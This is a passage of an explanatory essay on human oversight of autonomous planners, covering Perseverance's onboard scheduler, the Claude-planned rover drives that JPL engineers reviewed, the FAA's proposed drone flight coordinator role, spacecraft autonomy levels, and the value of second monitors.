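The rover also has to sleep, because being awake uses more power than its generator supplies. The planner decides when the rover sleeps and wakes, and can heat some parts while it sleeps. For every possible schedule, the planner projects the battery charge to the end of the plan and rejects start times that would take the charge below the limits people have set.

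Some equipment does not tolerate this flexibility. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm, has a narrow range of allowed temperatures and a complicated thermal design, so the team had to make special arrangements for it. Gaines reports that its measurements still improved because the planner now heats it for less time before use.

### An activity that ends early

In this invented example, the rover is to photograph a rock, drive away and photograph its new surroundings. Filming the sky is optional and would use 2 percentage points of battery charge. The first schedule leaves out the film because it would lower the charge at the end of the plan from 50.5% to 48.5%, below the 50% minimum that people have set.

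| Activity | First schedule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph the rock | 10:00–11:00 | 10:00–10:35 |
| Heat the wheel motors | 10:20–11:00 | 10:20–10:45 |
| Drive | 11:00–12:30 | 10:45–12:15 |
| Photograph the surroundings | 12:30–12:50 | 12:15–12:35 |
| Film the sky | left out | 12:35–12:45 |
| Sleep | from 12:50 | from 12:45 |

The photographs finish 25 minutes early, which triggers a new scheduling run. The scheduler would move the drive earlier, but the motors are predicted to be cold until 11:00, so it leaves the drive at its scheduled time. The day turns out warmer than predicted. At 10:45 the motors are ready and the rover is idle, so the plan controller starts the drive.

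The drive ends 15 minutes ahead of schedule, which triggers another run of the planner. If each hour awake uses 8 points of charge, those 15 minutes save 2 points, and the plan would now end with the battery at 52.5%. The film now fits, and adding it brings the final charge back to 50.5%.

But the photography may have ended early because the camera failed. The planner's response then depends on a condition that people set before the plan left Earth. A team that cares mainly about distance would require only that the photography has *finished* before the drive, so the rover would leave without its pictures. A team that wants this particular rock would require that the photography has *completed with success*, so the drive would drop out of the schedule and the rover would stay at the rock.

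Parjan and Gaines describe a test of such conditions. An engineer deliberately made one activity fail, and an activity that required its success dropped out of the plan. Two later activities still ran because they required only that the activity before them had finished or had never been scheduled. Without that condition, one failure could have removed the rest of the day's activities.

### Tests, trials and training

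Because nobody can stop a bad schedule on the day, people did much of their checking before the planner took over.

| When | Where | What people tested |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly spring 2022 | Simulators | 154 requirements in 32 groups of tests |
| July and November 2022 | The rover's twin on Earth | Whole plans, including a first drive |
| May to July 2023 | Perseverance | About 30 minutes of dummy activities, then heating and sleep, then a full day of real work |
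| August 2023 | The rover's twin on Earth | A rehearsal with the usual teams, tools and deadlines |

The simulator tests turned up 57 anomalies, and several of the critical ones involved heating. Engineers fixed some in the software and dealt with others by giving operators new rules. These rules protect the rover only as long as people remember them or a tool enforces them.

Chien's team also proved that the scheduler always finishes, by showing that every part of its calculation has a limited size. This is valuable because the processor has so many other tasks. But a similar proof for Remote Agent's planner would not have prevented the deadlock, which occurred in the program that carried out the plan.

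*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes how the mission prepared its staff. More than 150 people took part in a "flight school" of seven sessions, one of them on anomalies. The August rehearsal fully met all its listed objectives except the one on heating that continues from one plan into the next, which it partly met.

### One simulated day before each uplink

The team has to write and check each plan within a working day. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that by March 2025 a plan for a single Martian day, or sol, took under six hours on average. The team enters activities and limits in a tool called COCPIT. Copilot, a scheduler on the ground, uses the same algorithms as the rover's scheduler to produce the schedule the rover will probably follow. A detailed simulator then runs the commands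 through a copy of the rover's flight software.

The original idea was to simulate every way the day might go and prevent the bad outcomes, but the number of possibilities grows too fast with the number of activities. If each of 10 activities can end early, on time or late, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Simulating them all at one minute each would take 41 days.

The team now simulates the most likely day and deals with other problems if they occur. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is generally enough because the limits on activities leave few surprises. For example, most cameras work only in daylight, and instruments on the same arm cannot all be used at once. The order of activities may change, but the rover will not drill on a day planned for driving.

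This leaves most branches of the plan unsimulated. Unlike the Global Hawk's faulty contingency plan, these branches only rearrange activities whose commands people have already checked. The remaining danger is that an activity may be safe at one time of day but not at another, or after one activity but not after another. The time windows and conditions are meant to prevent this, but they work only if somebody thought of the combination.

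The ground tools can also make a plan less sensitive to small delays. If an activity that needs heating has less than 15 minutes of slack, COCPIT adds a dummy activity 20 minutes before it. The rover then wakes up and starts heating earlier, so a cold motor is less likely to delay the real activity beyond its window. This uses extra energy on days when the motor would have been warm anyway.

When Perseverance landed, software still covered only about 60 of roughly 800 flight rules, and each team checked most of the others by hand.

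### Tools that explain a schedule

People can often see why a scheduler put an activity at a bad time. For example, a colour photograph scheduled for night suggests that somebody forgot to require daylight. It is harder to tell why the scheduler left an activity out, because there is nothing on the timeline to inspect and the cause could be the battery, the heating, another activity or some combination of them.

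*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes Crosscheck, a tool that displays the schedule, explains why activities failed to fit and suggests which limits to relax. For the weather measurement that lost its place to the rock analysis, a useful explanation would be that the analysis occupies 10:00 to 11:00. The team could then give the weather measurement a higher priority or prevent the analysis from starting before 11:00.

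However, people need to check the tool's suggestions to relax a limit. Relaxing a limit that was an arbitrary guess does no harm. If the limit protects a motor from the cold, relaxing it may fit the activity into the schedule but can damage the rover. People have to remember why each limit exists, especially near the end of a six-hour shift.

The tools explain the schedule that Copilot predicts, and Copilot uses the same algorithms as the planner on Mars. This makes its predictions realistic, but a mistake in those algorithms would appear in both the predicted schedule and the one made on Mars, as with the ground copy of Remote Agent's planner.

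In March 2025 the mission was using three different models of the rover's power, which nobody had reconciled. The ground model is cautious and often predicts too little energy for an optional activity that the rover then carries out. The team has learned to leave optional activities out of the power calculation and rely on the planner to skip them if the battery is low.

Some workarounds for heating also reduce safety margins in ways users don't see. As a result, Hazelrig and colleagues write, it sometimes "seems like the rover doesn't obey the laws of physics". This makes errors harder to recognise. If controllers often see harmless behaviour they can't explain, they have less reason to investigate the next strange reading, which may be a real fault.

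The mission also trains people not to expect too much of the planner. The planner starts about nine in ten activities as early as their windows allow, even when waiting would save energy. A controller who knows this won't mistake an early start for a fault, and can narrow the window if a later start would be better.

### Reconstructing the day after downlink

When data arrive from Mars, people reconstruct what the rover did and when, in a record called the as-run plan. For roughly the first six months, a specialist called the "OBP Chair" produced this record and helped others interpret it. Other engineers then took over the work.

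Ground controllers first see the planner's decisions in the as-run plan, which often arrives too late for them to change the effects. It does help them prepare the next plan, which has to start from the rover's actual state. In the invented example, the as-run plan would show that the photographs ended 25 minutes early, but somebody would have to check the activity's status and the pictures to find out whether the camera had failed. If the rover had driven away without the pictures it needed, the next plan could send it back, but that would take an extra day or two.

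Between October 2023 and September 2025, each plan covered 1.7 sols on average, so controllers could correct a plan less than once a day. The monitors on the rover therefore have to catch any fault that would drain the battery within hours, while controllers have weeks to notice a schedule that wastes half an hour every afternoon.

This work needs experienced staff. Maimone, Verma and colleagues report in *Roving on the Edge* that 25 people, or 53% of the team responsible for driving, the arm and sampling, left between September 2024 and December 2025. Because of budget cuts, the mission replaced only 40% of them. The paper calls the period very productive despite the losses, but productivity does not measure how many errors people catch.

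### The record to September 2025

By 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols, according to Chien. The scheduler had run 10,688 times, or about 16 times per sol. The rover had completed 11,864 activities that people requested, driven 17.4 km and collected eight rock cores under the planner's control.

The planner had caused few problems. Gaines lists five reports of flaws in its flight software during the first year, two of which involved a lost activity. In one, the planner failed to schedule an activity, only partly because of its software. In the other, an unusual way of activating a plan exposed a flaw, and the rover rejected the plan file.

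Waldram's broader count includes the new ground tools and procedures. The new system was the subject of 25 of the mission's 159 anomaly reports between the switch and March 2025. Six of the 25 related to activity failures, and flawed heating data from the ground caused about half of those. Far more reports described problems that people or the simulator caught on Earth than problems on the rover, which is good evidence that the checks before uplink find real errors.

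No anomaly forced the mission to go back to fixed times. The mission did use them during solar conjunction in November 2023, when the Sun came between Earth and Mars, and it still uses them for flight software updates and recovery from safe mode. Before the switch, the team had set criteria for going back, such as repeated shifts of eight hours or more for single-sol plans, a gap in the simulator's checks, or almost any unexplained heating problem. Because these criteria were so easy to meet, the lack of a forced return is stronger evidence that the new method works than if only damage to the rover had counted.

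The benefits are easier to count. Chien's informal analysis of more than 300 sols found that the rover had carried out 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to its other activities. In October 2026, Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity, paper finds* reported a gain in science productivity of more than 10%. Chien and colleagues wrote the same month that idle time had fallen significantly. Almost all of these figures come from people who built the planner or run the mission, but they also have the best access to the data.

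### Poor schedules that nobody notices

The record gives a rough upper limit on the rate of serious failures. Suppose every plan has the same chance *p* of causing a problem that forces a return to fixed times. The chance of no such problem in 384 plans is (1 − *p*)³⁸⁴. This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds 0.78%, so a rate above about one serious failure in 128 plans is hard to reconcile with the record.

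Using all 10,688 scheduling runs instead would give a limit of about one in 3,600, but that would be misleading because most runs on the same sol involve the same activities, weather and constraints, so they are not independent tests.

We can learn little from either calculation about schedules that are merely poor. A rover that skips a useful measurement, or makes it at a bad hour, still looks healthy. If people identify 2% of plans as poor but recognise only a quarter of the poor ones, the true share is 8%. The mission's record doesn't include the recognition rate.

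An average productivity gain doesn't show that the plan was good on every sol. If 95 sols in 100 yield 12% more science than before and the other five yield 20% less, the average gain is still 10.4%.

Waldram describes how the planner started filming dust devils two hours earlier than scheduled. The earlier time turned out to be better, and a scientist was delighted. If it had been worse, the film would have shown an empty plain, and people would probably have attributed that to bad luck.

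The planner can also obey a limit in a way that wastes energy. When the battery is nearly full, the planner keeps the rover's computer awake to avoid charging past the maximum. This leaves the battery with less charge than the usual method of shedding surplus energy would. The team noticed this problem, evidently from the battery readings.

Two people could estimate how many poor schedules they miss by reviewing the same past schedules separately. Suppose one finds 20 poor schedules and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's 20, so probably found about half of all the poor schedules, which would make the total about 30. Together they found 25, leaving about five that both missed. If both rely on Copilot, however, they will tend to miss the same schedules, and the estimate will be too low.

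Engineers could also have a computer do the comparison. After a downlink, they know how long each activity took and how warm each motor was. A computer on Earth has time to backtrack, so it could search for the best schedule for that day from these data and show which opportunities the rover missed, without anyone having to recognise them. People would still have to decide how much each activity was worth.

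### A route planned on Earth

In December 2025 Perseverance drove two routes that Anthropic's Claude models had planned on Earth. It covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The onboard planner presumably still chose when the drives started.

Human drivers normally plan a route as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They study images and slopes, and look for sand and rocks that could trap or damage the rover. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into soft sand and never got out.

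Claude worked from orbital images, slope data and information that JPL's engineers provided from their years of driving the rover. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how the model joined ten-metre segments into a path, reviewed its work and revised the waypoints. Claude then wrote the route in the mission's command language.

Before sending the plan to Mars, engineers ran the commands through a simulated rover and reviewed the route themselves. They made only minor changes. Part of the route passed through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Images from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers divided that part of the route more finely than Claude had.

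JPL's announcement says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". This can only be true of the first version, because the drivers changed the route before the rover used it.

The drivers corrected the plan using ground-level images that the planner didn't have. These gave them an independent view of a place where the route had little room for error. From the orbital images alone, they might have judged the corridor as Claude did. An orbital map that the team sent to the rover that month for another purpose had pixels 50 cm across, so a half-metre rock would fill only one pixel.

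Neither account mentions whether the drivers sketched their own route before they saw Claude's. In the experiment, airline pilots who started from a finished route examined some of its risky legs less closely. The rover drivers had more time and were probably on their guard because this was a first attempt, but they could become complacent later.

### What the simulated rover can check

The simulation covered more than 500,000 variables. JPL says it was run to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic says it checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the route. Both descriptions may be true, but the two kinds of check would catch different errors.

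A compatibility check can find a command that the rover would reject or that would turn a wheel too far. A position check can find a waypoint that would put the rover against a boulder, if the boulder is on the simulator's map. Neither check can detect soft sand that the simulator models as firm ground.

The number of variables in the simulation therefore doesn't show how much of the risk it covers. The simulation could track every motor current and temperature for the entire drive and still model the terrain incorrectly. DART's simulator had a similar gap in its model of the GPS receiver.

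Human drivers have also misjudged the ground on Mars. In autumn 2024 the mission planned to climb Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees that resembled ground both Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed. Maimone and colleagues report that the ground was so loose that many drives ended in a fault. The drivers tried going backwards and across the slope, and eventually reached rockier ground with better grip. The original route would presumably have passed a simulation that assumed ordinary soil.

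On such ground the rover has to protect itself. It compares images to measure how far it has moved, and it can stop if its wheels slip too much. Because this check uses measured movement instead of a prediction, it can catch an error that drivers, Claude and the simulator all share, but only after the rover has started to slip.

### What two drives can establish

The drives showed that Claude can produce a route that Perseverance can follow after review and small changes. Two drives are too few to give a useful estimate of the failure rate. Both would succeed 81% of the time if one route in ten led to a failed drive, and 25% of the time if half did. It would take about 300 drives without a failure to be reasonably confident that the rate was below one in 100.

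The two routes add up to 456 metres. That is about 1% of Perseverance's total distance, which had passed 45 km by October 2026, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). The drives were not unusually long either, as the rover had covered 411.7 metres in a single sol in June 2025.

The drives' success also depended partly on the rover's own navigation. Perseverance can steer around obstacles between waypoints, and it has done more than 90% of its driving autonomously. If a waypoint route passed too close to a rock, the rover might have gone around it, and the drive would still have counted as a success. To separate Claude's contribution from the rover's, engineers would need to compare the planned path with the actual one and check the reason for each detour.

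According to Anthropic, the engineers estimate that using Claude would halve the time needed to plan a route. Whether that makes the rover safer depends on how the team uses the time saved. Suppose the team spends three hours planning and one hour checking. Halving the planning time would free an hour and a half, which could more than double the time spent on checks. But if the team used that time to plan more drives, each route would get no more attention than before.

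Shadow mode would allow a larger test without risking the rover. Claude could plan routes for hundreds of past drives, and drivers could review a mix of its routes, human routes and routes with deliberate mistakes, without knowing which was which. If they caught 45 of 50 planted mistakes, the true detection rate would probably lie between 78% and 97%. That would be much better evidence than two successful drives of how well drivers catch mistakes, though it wouldn't test the driving itself.

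### Limits in advance or a finished plan

The onboard planner and Claude both produce plans that people have to trust, but people check them at different stages. They approve the limits within which the onboard planner chooses a schedule, whereas they approved the actual waypoints of Claude's route.

| | Onboard planner | Claude's route |
|---|---|---|
| What people approve | Activities, time windows and limits | A finished list of waypoints |
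| What can change afterwards | Times, order and optional activities | The path between waypoints |
| Work for people if there are more plans | Little for each new schedule | A new review of each route |
| Error that can get through | A permitted schedule that nobody wanted | A hazard missing from the images and the simulation |

A limit, such as a minimum battery charge of 40%, applies to every schedule the planner can produce, including the thousands that nobody simulates. It works even when no controller is awake. But people have to think of the danger first and express it as a limit that software can check. Nobody would have thought to forbid filming the sky two hours early, for example, though in that case the early start was an improvement.

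People inspecting a finished route can object to problems that no rule covers, such as a corridor that looks too tight, but they have to notice them every time. If JPL achieves its aim of drives several kilometres long, a route made of ten-metre segments would have hundreds of segments, and a rover driver who spent one minute on each would need most of a shift.

Rover drivers already have a way to combine the two methods. They can mark keep-out zones, which the rover's navigation software avoids when it chooses a path. If drivers marked these zones from the ground-level images before opening Claude's route, they would form their own view of the ground first, and software could check every version of the route against the zones. Beyond the range of the rover's cameras, drivers would have only the orbital images that Claude also used.

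## Who is assigned to watch: drone rules, autonomy levels and second monitors

The team that checks Perseverance's plans has several hours for each one, while one person at a drone delivery company may watch many flights at once. The FAA is about to define that person's job in its Part 108 rule, which would let companies routinely fly drones beyond anyone's sight, at or below 400 feet (120 metres).

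The FAA (2025) published its proposal on 7 August and received 1,025,014 comments. The rule was still not final in early December 2026. A White House office had been reviewing it since 10 July, and the legal deadline was 7 December, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. Pete Meachum, the Transportation Department's chief of staff, told an industry event that "what's been out in the public is very much what's coming," according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The details below come from the proposal and could still change.

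### Two jobs in place of one pilot

Under Part 107, the US rules for small drones since 2016, a licensed remote pilot is in charge of each flight. The pilot normally keeps the drone in sight, decides what it does and is responsible for the result. DroneLife notes that this was true even of pilots flying for a company.

Part 108 would split the job between an operations supervisor and a flight coordinator. The supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of all the company's flights, and would make sure flights follow the rules and staff are properly trained. According to Pilot Institute, a drone training school, the proposal makes this person the "final authority". The coordinator would do the ground controller's work of overseeing aircraft in flight and intervening if necessary.

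| | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for safety | The remote pilot | The company, through its operations supervisor |
| Watches the flight | The same pilot, normally by eye | The flight coordinator, through status reports |
| Intervenes | The same pilot, by flying the drone | The flight coordinator, mostly through high-level commands |
| Needs an FAA licence | Yes | No, in either job |
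| Aircraft per person | One, without a waiver | As many as the coordinator can safely manage |

The company would decide whether a supervisor is qualified. A coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the make and model of drone, and at least five hours in every 12 months to stay current.

The split puts responsibility on the people who control the working conditions. The company decides how many drones each coordinator watches and how long the shifts last. If the law held only coordinators responsible, a company could overwork them, as the planners were overworked before the Global Hawk accident, and leave them to take the blame.

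But the person with final authority is usually not the one watching. In the prison example, a phone call to a supervisor could use up the time left to act. A coordinator therefore needs permission to act first and explain later. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* ("beyond visual line of sight") lists intervention among the coordinator's duties, which is consistent with giving coordinators that permission.

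Flying beyond sight also removes direct observation as a source of evidence. Someone watching the drone itself could have seen that it was over the prison yard while the laptop showed it on course. A coordinator several kilometres away has only the reports, unless the company adds an outside source such as a camera picture.

### What a coordinator can see and do

Before a flight, the company would declare one or more blocks of airspace where the drone will fly, with start and end times. During the flight, software would check whether the drone stays within those blocks and times. The FAA calls this conformance monitoring.

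Conformance monitoring can catch a drone that strays from its declared airspace, but it doesn't test whether the plan was good. If the declared airspace included the direct line between the hospital and the clinic, the drone could fly home across the prison without triggering an alert. Like the comparison with a simulated twin, conformance monitoring can also miss a false position estimate and raise an alert over a correct detour.

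The coordinator would mostly respond with high-level commands, which could be as simple as "hold" or "return". These commands rely on the drone's own software, so a false position estimate would also take the drone off its route home.

### How many aircraft one person may oversee

The proposal sets no single limit on how many aircraft one coordinator may oversee. A company could not give a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions (Nilsson, 2025, *The BVLOS Rulemaking*). The manufacturer's manual would have to state a ratio of aircraft to coordinators, and the FAA would judge requests to fly several drones at once case by case. The proposal's fixed caps, such as 100 aircraft for package delivery and 25 for aerial surveying, apply to a company's permit, not to each coordinator.

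The ratio of drones to coordinators depends heavily on what counts as an emergency. Suppose a coordinator needs one minute to deal with a drone, and each drone that needs help must get it within three minutes. The coordinator might manage 20 drones if they need help only occasionally and one at a time, but at most three if a storm can affect all of them at once. A manufacturer could defend either number, but has a reason to prefer the higher one because it makes the drones cheaper to run.

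The FAA could test the ratios against experience. Manufacturers would have to collect flight data and keep them for at least two years, and companies would have to report events such as precautionary landings, lost communication and malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorised area. The reportable events don't include a wrong plan that a coordinator stopped in time or a correct plan that a coordinator needlessly put on hold. The FAA could learn how often flights go wrong, but it would need counts of both kinds of intervention to work out how much the coordinators help.

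### The objections and the FAA's answer

The main dispute about coordinators is over their training. *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025), from the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of 39 unions, calls five hours too low because other commercial operations require at least 25 hours on paying flights with a check pilot. The federation wants drone staff certified to the same standard as commercial pilots. DroneXL (2025) reported that Pilot Institute compared coordinators with airline dispatchers, who need a certificate and 200 hours of training, and warned that companies could get by with minimal courses. Pilot Institute proposed that coordinators hold a Part 107 certificate with an extra rating for autonomous flights.

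DroneUp also opposes dropping the remote pilot, although it is a drone company. It finds the title "flight coordinator" ambiguous and would at least align the training with the existing FAA standard for staff in air-ambulance control centres. But smaller companies complained that the proposal already demands more staff and paperwork than they can afford.

Hours of experience may be a poor measure of how well someone can recognise a wrong plan. Suppose a flight lasts 20 minutes and one flight in 1,000 involves a wrong plan. A trainee who watches one drone at a time sees 15 flights in five hours and has a 1.5% chance of seeing a wrong plan. After 25 hours the chance is still about 7%. Simulator practice could give trainees this experience, as it could for Watchkeeper's crews. The unions want the first supervised hours to be on commercial flights, because training never fully reproduces them.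 Those flights would be a good way to learn the routine but would teach trainees little about rare errors.

Other commenters objected to losing manual control. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary of the comments, reports the argument that high-level commands remove human intervention as a safeguard and would ground companies whose pilots now fly by hand. Drone U's *Part 108* accepts the two new roles but calls for keeping a manual override for degraded conditions. An override would be most useful when the drone's position estimate has failed but its camera still works, because a person could then steer by landmarks. It would be less useful when the radio link is poor, and it would also give people a new way to interrupt a correct plan.

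So far the FAA's answer is the reasoning in its proposal, which is that pilot certificates suit a person who controls an aircraft from the flight deck, and that the pilot's role is shrinking as drones become more autonomous. The unions reply that somebody on the ground still has many of a pilot's duties. The FAA has to respond to significant objections when it issues the final rule. It reopened the comment period until 11 February 2026, but only for questions about right of way and devices that make aircraft electronically visible, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. More than half of the original comments had been about right of way.

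### From approving plans to occasional oversight

The flight coordinator's job assumes a particular division of work between drone and human. In *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Baker and Phillips (2025) set out six such divisions for spacecraft, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars. At Level 0, the spacecraft can only put itself into safe mode, and people on the ground do all the analysis. At Level 1, it also reports its own assessment of its situation but still takes every command from the ground. Human duties change most at the higher levels. The last column of the table is an inference from those duties.

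| Level | What the spacecraft does | What people on the ground do | What the reports have to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Forecasts risks and proposes remedies | Evaluate, change and approve the plans | The whole plan and the reasons for it, before it takes effect |
| 3 | Handles faults itself and proposes mission plans | Approve mission plans and monitor the rest | Mission plans in advance, fault responses soon afterwards |
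| 4 | Makes and carries out mission plans | Monitor decisions on a regular schedule | A full record of decisions and results, in time to act on it |
| 5 | Also sets the mission's parameters | Check occasionally | Answers on request, and some sign of when to ask |

Level 2 is approval mode. At Level 4, people can catch a wrong decision only if a scheduled review comes soon enough. Suppose a wrong decision at a random moment ruins the spacecraft after *h* hours, controllers need *d* hours to respond, and they review the decisions every *T* hours. If *h* − *d* is less than *T*, the chance that a review comes in time is

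(*h* − *d*) ÷ *T*

If a problem causes harm in 12 hours and responding takes four, a daily review has an 8/24, or 33%, chance of happening in time. With a weekly review, as might happen at Level 5, the chance drops to about 5%. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises the error. Either schedule is frequent enough for a problem that takes a month to do damage, but the spacecraft has to handle fast problems itself, as Perseverance does.

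The autonomy level also changes what controllers have to look at. At Level 1, they use other telemetry to confirm the spacecraft's assessment of its situation. Baker and Phillips explain that communication moves from almost raw data at the low levels towards tasks, goals and finally strategy, and that from Level 3 the spacecraft increasingly determines what is communicated. This reduces transmission time and the amount controllers have to read, but it can also remove the measurements that would expose a false state estimate. Controllers at Level 4 or 5 still need to check the spacecraft's assessment against other telemetry, as they do at Level 1.

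A level doesn't show how many spacecraft each person watches, either. Baker and Phillips apply the same descriptions to a single satellite and to a swarm. A controller who reviews 50 satellites a day and another who reviews one could both be working at Level 4. The levels also don't cover a spacecraft like Autonomy-1, whose controllers can read every report but can't act on any of them.

These gaps matter less when the scale is used as intended, to explain autonomy to lawmakers, officials and the public. Baker and Phillips acknowledge that its terms are loose and that it offers little help to designers. A safety case that cites only a level leaves out the review interval, the number of vehicles and the evidence in the reports.

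Baker and Phillips also propose a matching scale for ground software. At its Level 4, the software decides which commands to send, and people monitor it on a regular schedule. If the spacecraft and the ground system are both at Level 4, a person is checking the ground software's record of how it handled the spacecraft. The ground software is then a second monitor, and it adds protection only if it doesn't repeat the spacecraft's mistakes.

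### What a second monitor adds

Suppose two people each miss 30% of wrong plans. If they work independently, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If the second person always relies on the first, every plan that gets past one gets past both, and the figure is still 30%. In practice the second person might rely on the first for a share *r* of the plans and check the others independently:

share missed by both = 0.3 × (*r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.3)

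If *r* is one half, they miss 19.5%, so half of the expected gain has gone.

Two people can also miss the same wrong plan without relying on each other. Suppose 20% of wrong plans leave no trace in the status report, and each person misses one in eight of the rest. Each person then misses 30% in total, as before. Together they miss all of the plans that leave no trace but only one in 64 of the others, or about 21% overall. A third person looking at the same report would lower this only to about 20%. A camera picture that revealed half of the errors missing from the report would reduce it far more.

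In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues tested whether a partner helps people catch an automated aid's mistakes. Students did a simulated flying task with an aid, alone or in two-person crews. The crews were about as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid failed to report, and to follow its advice when other readings contradicted it. If crew members had checked independently and as carefully as people working alone, the crews should have missed far fewer events. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow contradicted advice, but no less likely to miss unreported events. A 2001 follow-up by Mosier and colleagues found the bias in professional crews too.

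People may also put less effort into a shared task, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey found that people with a partner checked the automation less than people working alone. A second person still helps if the drop in effort is modest. But if sharing the work raises each person's miss rate from 30% to 55%, the two together miss 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 30%, the same as one person working alone.

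The benefit also depends on who may stop a plan. Suppose each monitor also stops 5% of correct plans, independently of the other.

| Arrangement | Wrong plans missed | Correct plans stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 30% | 5% |
| Two monitors, either may stop a plan | 9% | 9.75% |
| Two monitors, both must agree to stop it | 51% | 0.25% |

A company that requires the supervisor's consent before a coordinator may intervene is using the arrangement in the last row, and will miss more wrong plans than if the coordinator worked alone. That could be sensible for a drastic command such as an engine cut, where a false rejection destroys the aircraft, but it makes little sense for a command to hover.

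A second monitor also takes time away from other work. By the earlier workload figures, two coordinators splitting 12 drones are each busy 60% of the time. If both checked every plan, the checks would take 120% of each coordinator's time. The company would have to pay for more staff hours or reserve the second check for the plans that could do the most harm, such as a new route over a crowd.

Companies can make the second check more independent by giving the two people different evidence. One could compare the route with the map while the other compares the drone's reported position with its camera picture. They should record their judgements before they talk, and the company should count the errors each person catches separately so that neither can rely on the other to do the checking.

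### Writing the duty down

An order to "monitor the flight" leaves most of these questions open. The table shows how a company could assign the duty for the drone that carries blood samples.

| What to specify | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Person | One named coordinator, from take-off to landing |
| Information | The planned route and forbidden zones on one map, the battery's voltage, the reason for each new plan and a camera picture |
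| Authority | May order the drone to hold or land without asking anyone |
| Time | Has 85 seconds to notice and judge a new plan |
| Handover | Keeps the duty until a successor has stated the current plan and accepted it |

The coordinator has 85 seconds because the drone was 90 seconds from the prison, and reports and commands take five. If the drone could turn back as close as 300 metres from the boundary, the coordinator would have 25 seconds. The company should plan for the shortest time it allows, or forbid the drone to turn back so close to the prison. It also has to make sure the coordinator's other duties leave those seconds free.

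The FAA's proposal would require companies to record which staff they assign to each flight. Naming them matters because two people can each assume that the other is watching. If the record lists two people, it should also show when the second took over, so that it is possible to establish later who should have seen a warning.

Under the proposal, staff could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, so a 24-hour service has to hand over at least once a day. The incoming coordinator needs to know the current plan, any open alerts and any command the drone has not yet confirmed. If the second coordinator takes three minutes to log in after the first leaves, nobody is monitoring for twice as long as the drone needed to reach the prison.

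An emergency can also force a handover in the middle of a shift. Suppose three coordinators can each manage at most six drones, and one of them has to give full attention to a failing drone. If each coordinator already has six, nobody can take over the other five. If each has five, the two colleagues can take over only two of the remaining four. If each has four, they can take over all of the remaining three. The company should therefore normally assign 12 drones to this team, even though it could manage 18 when there is no emergency.
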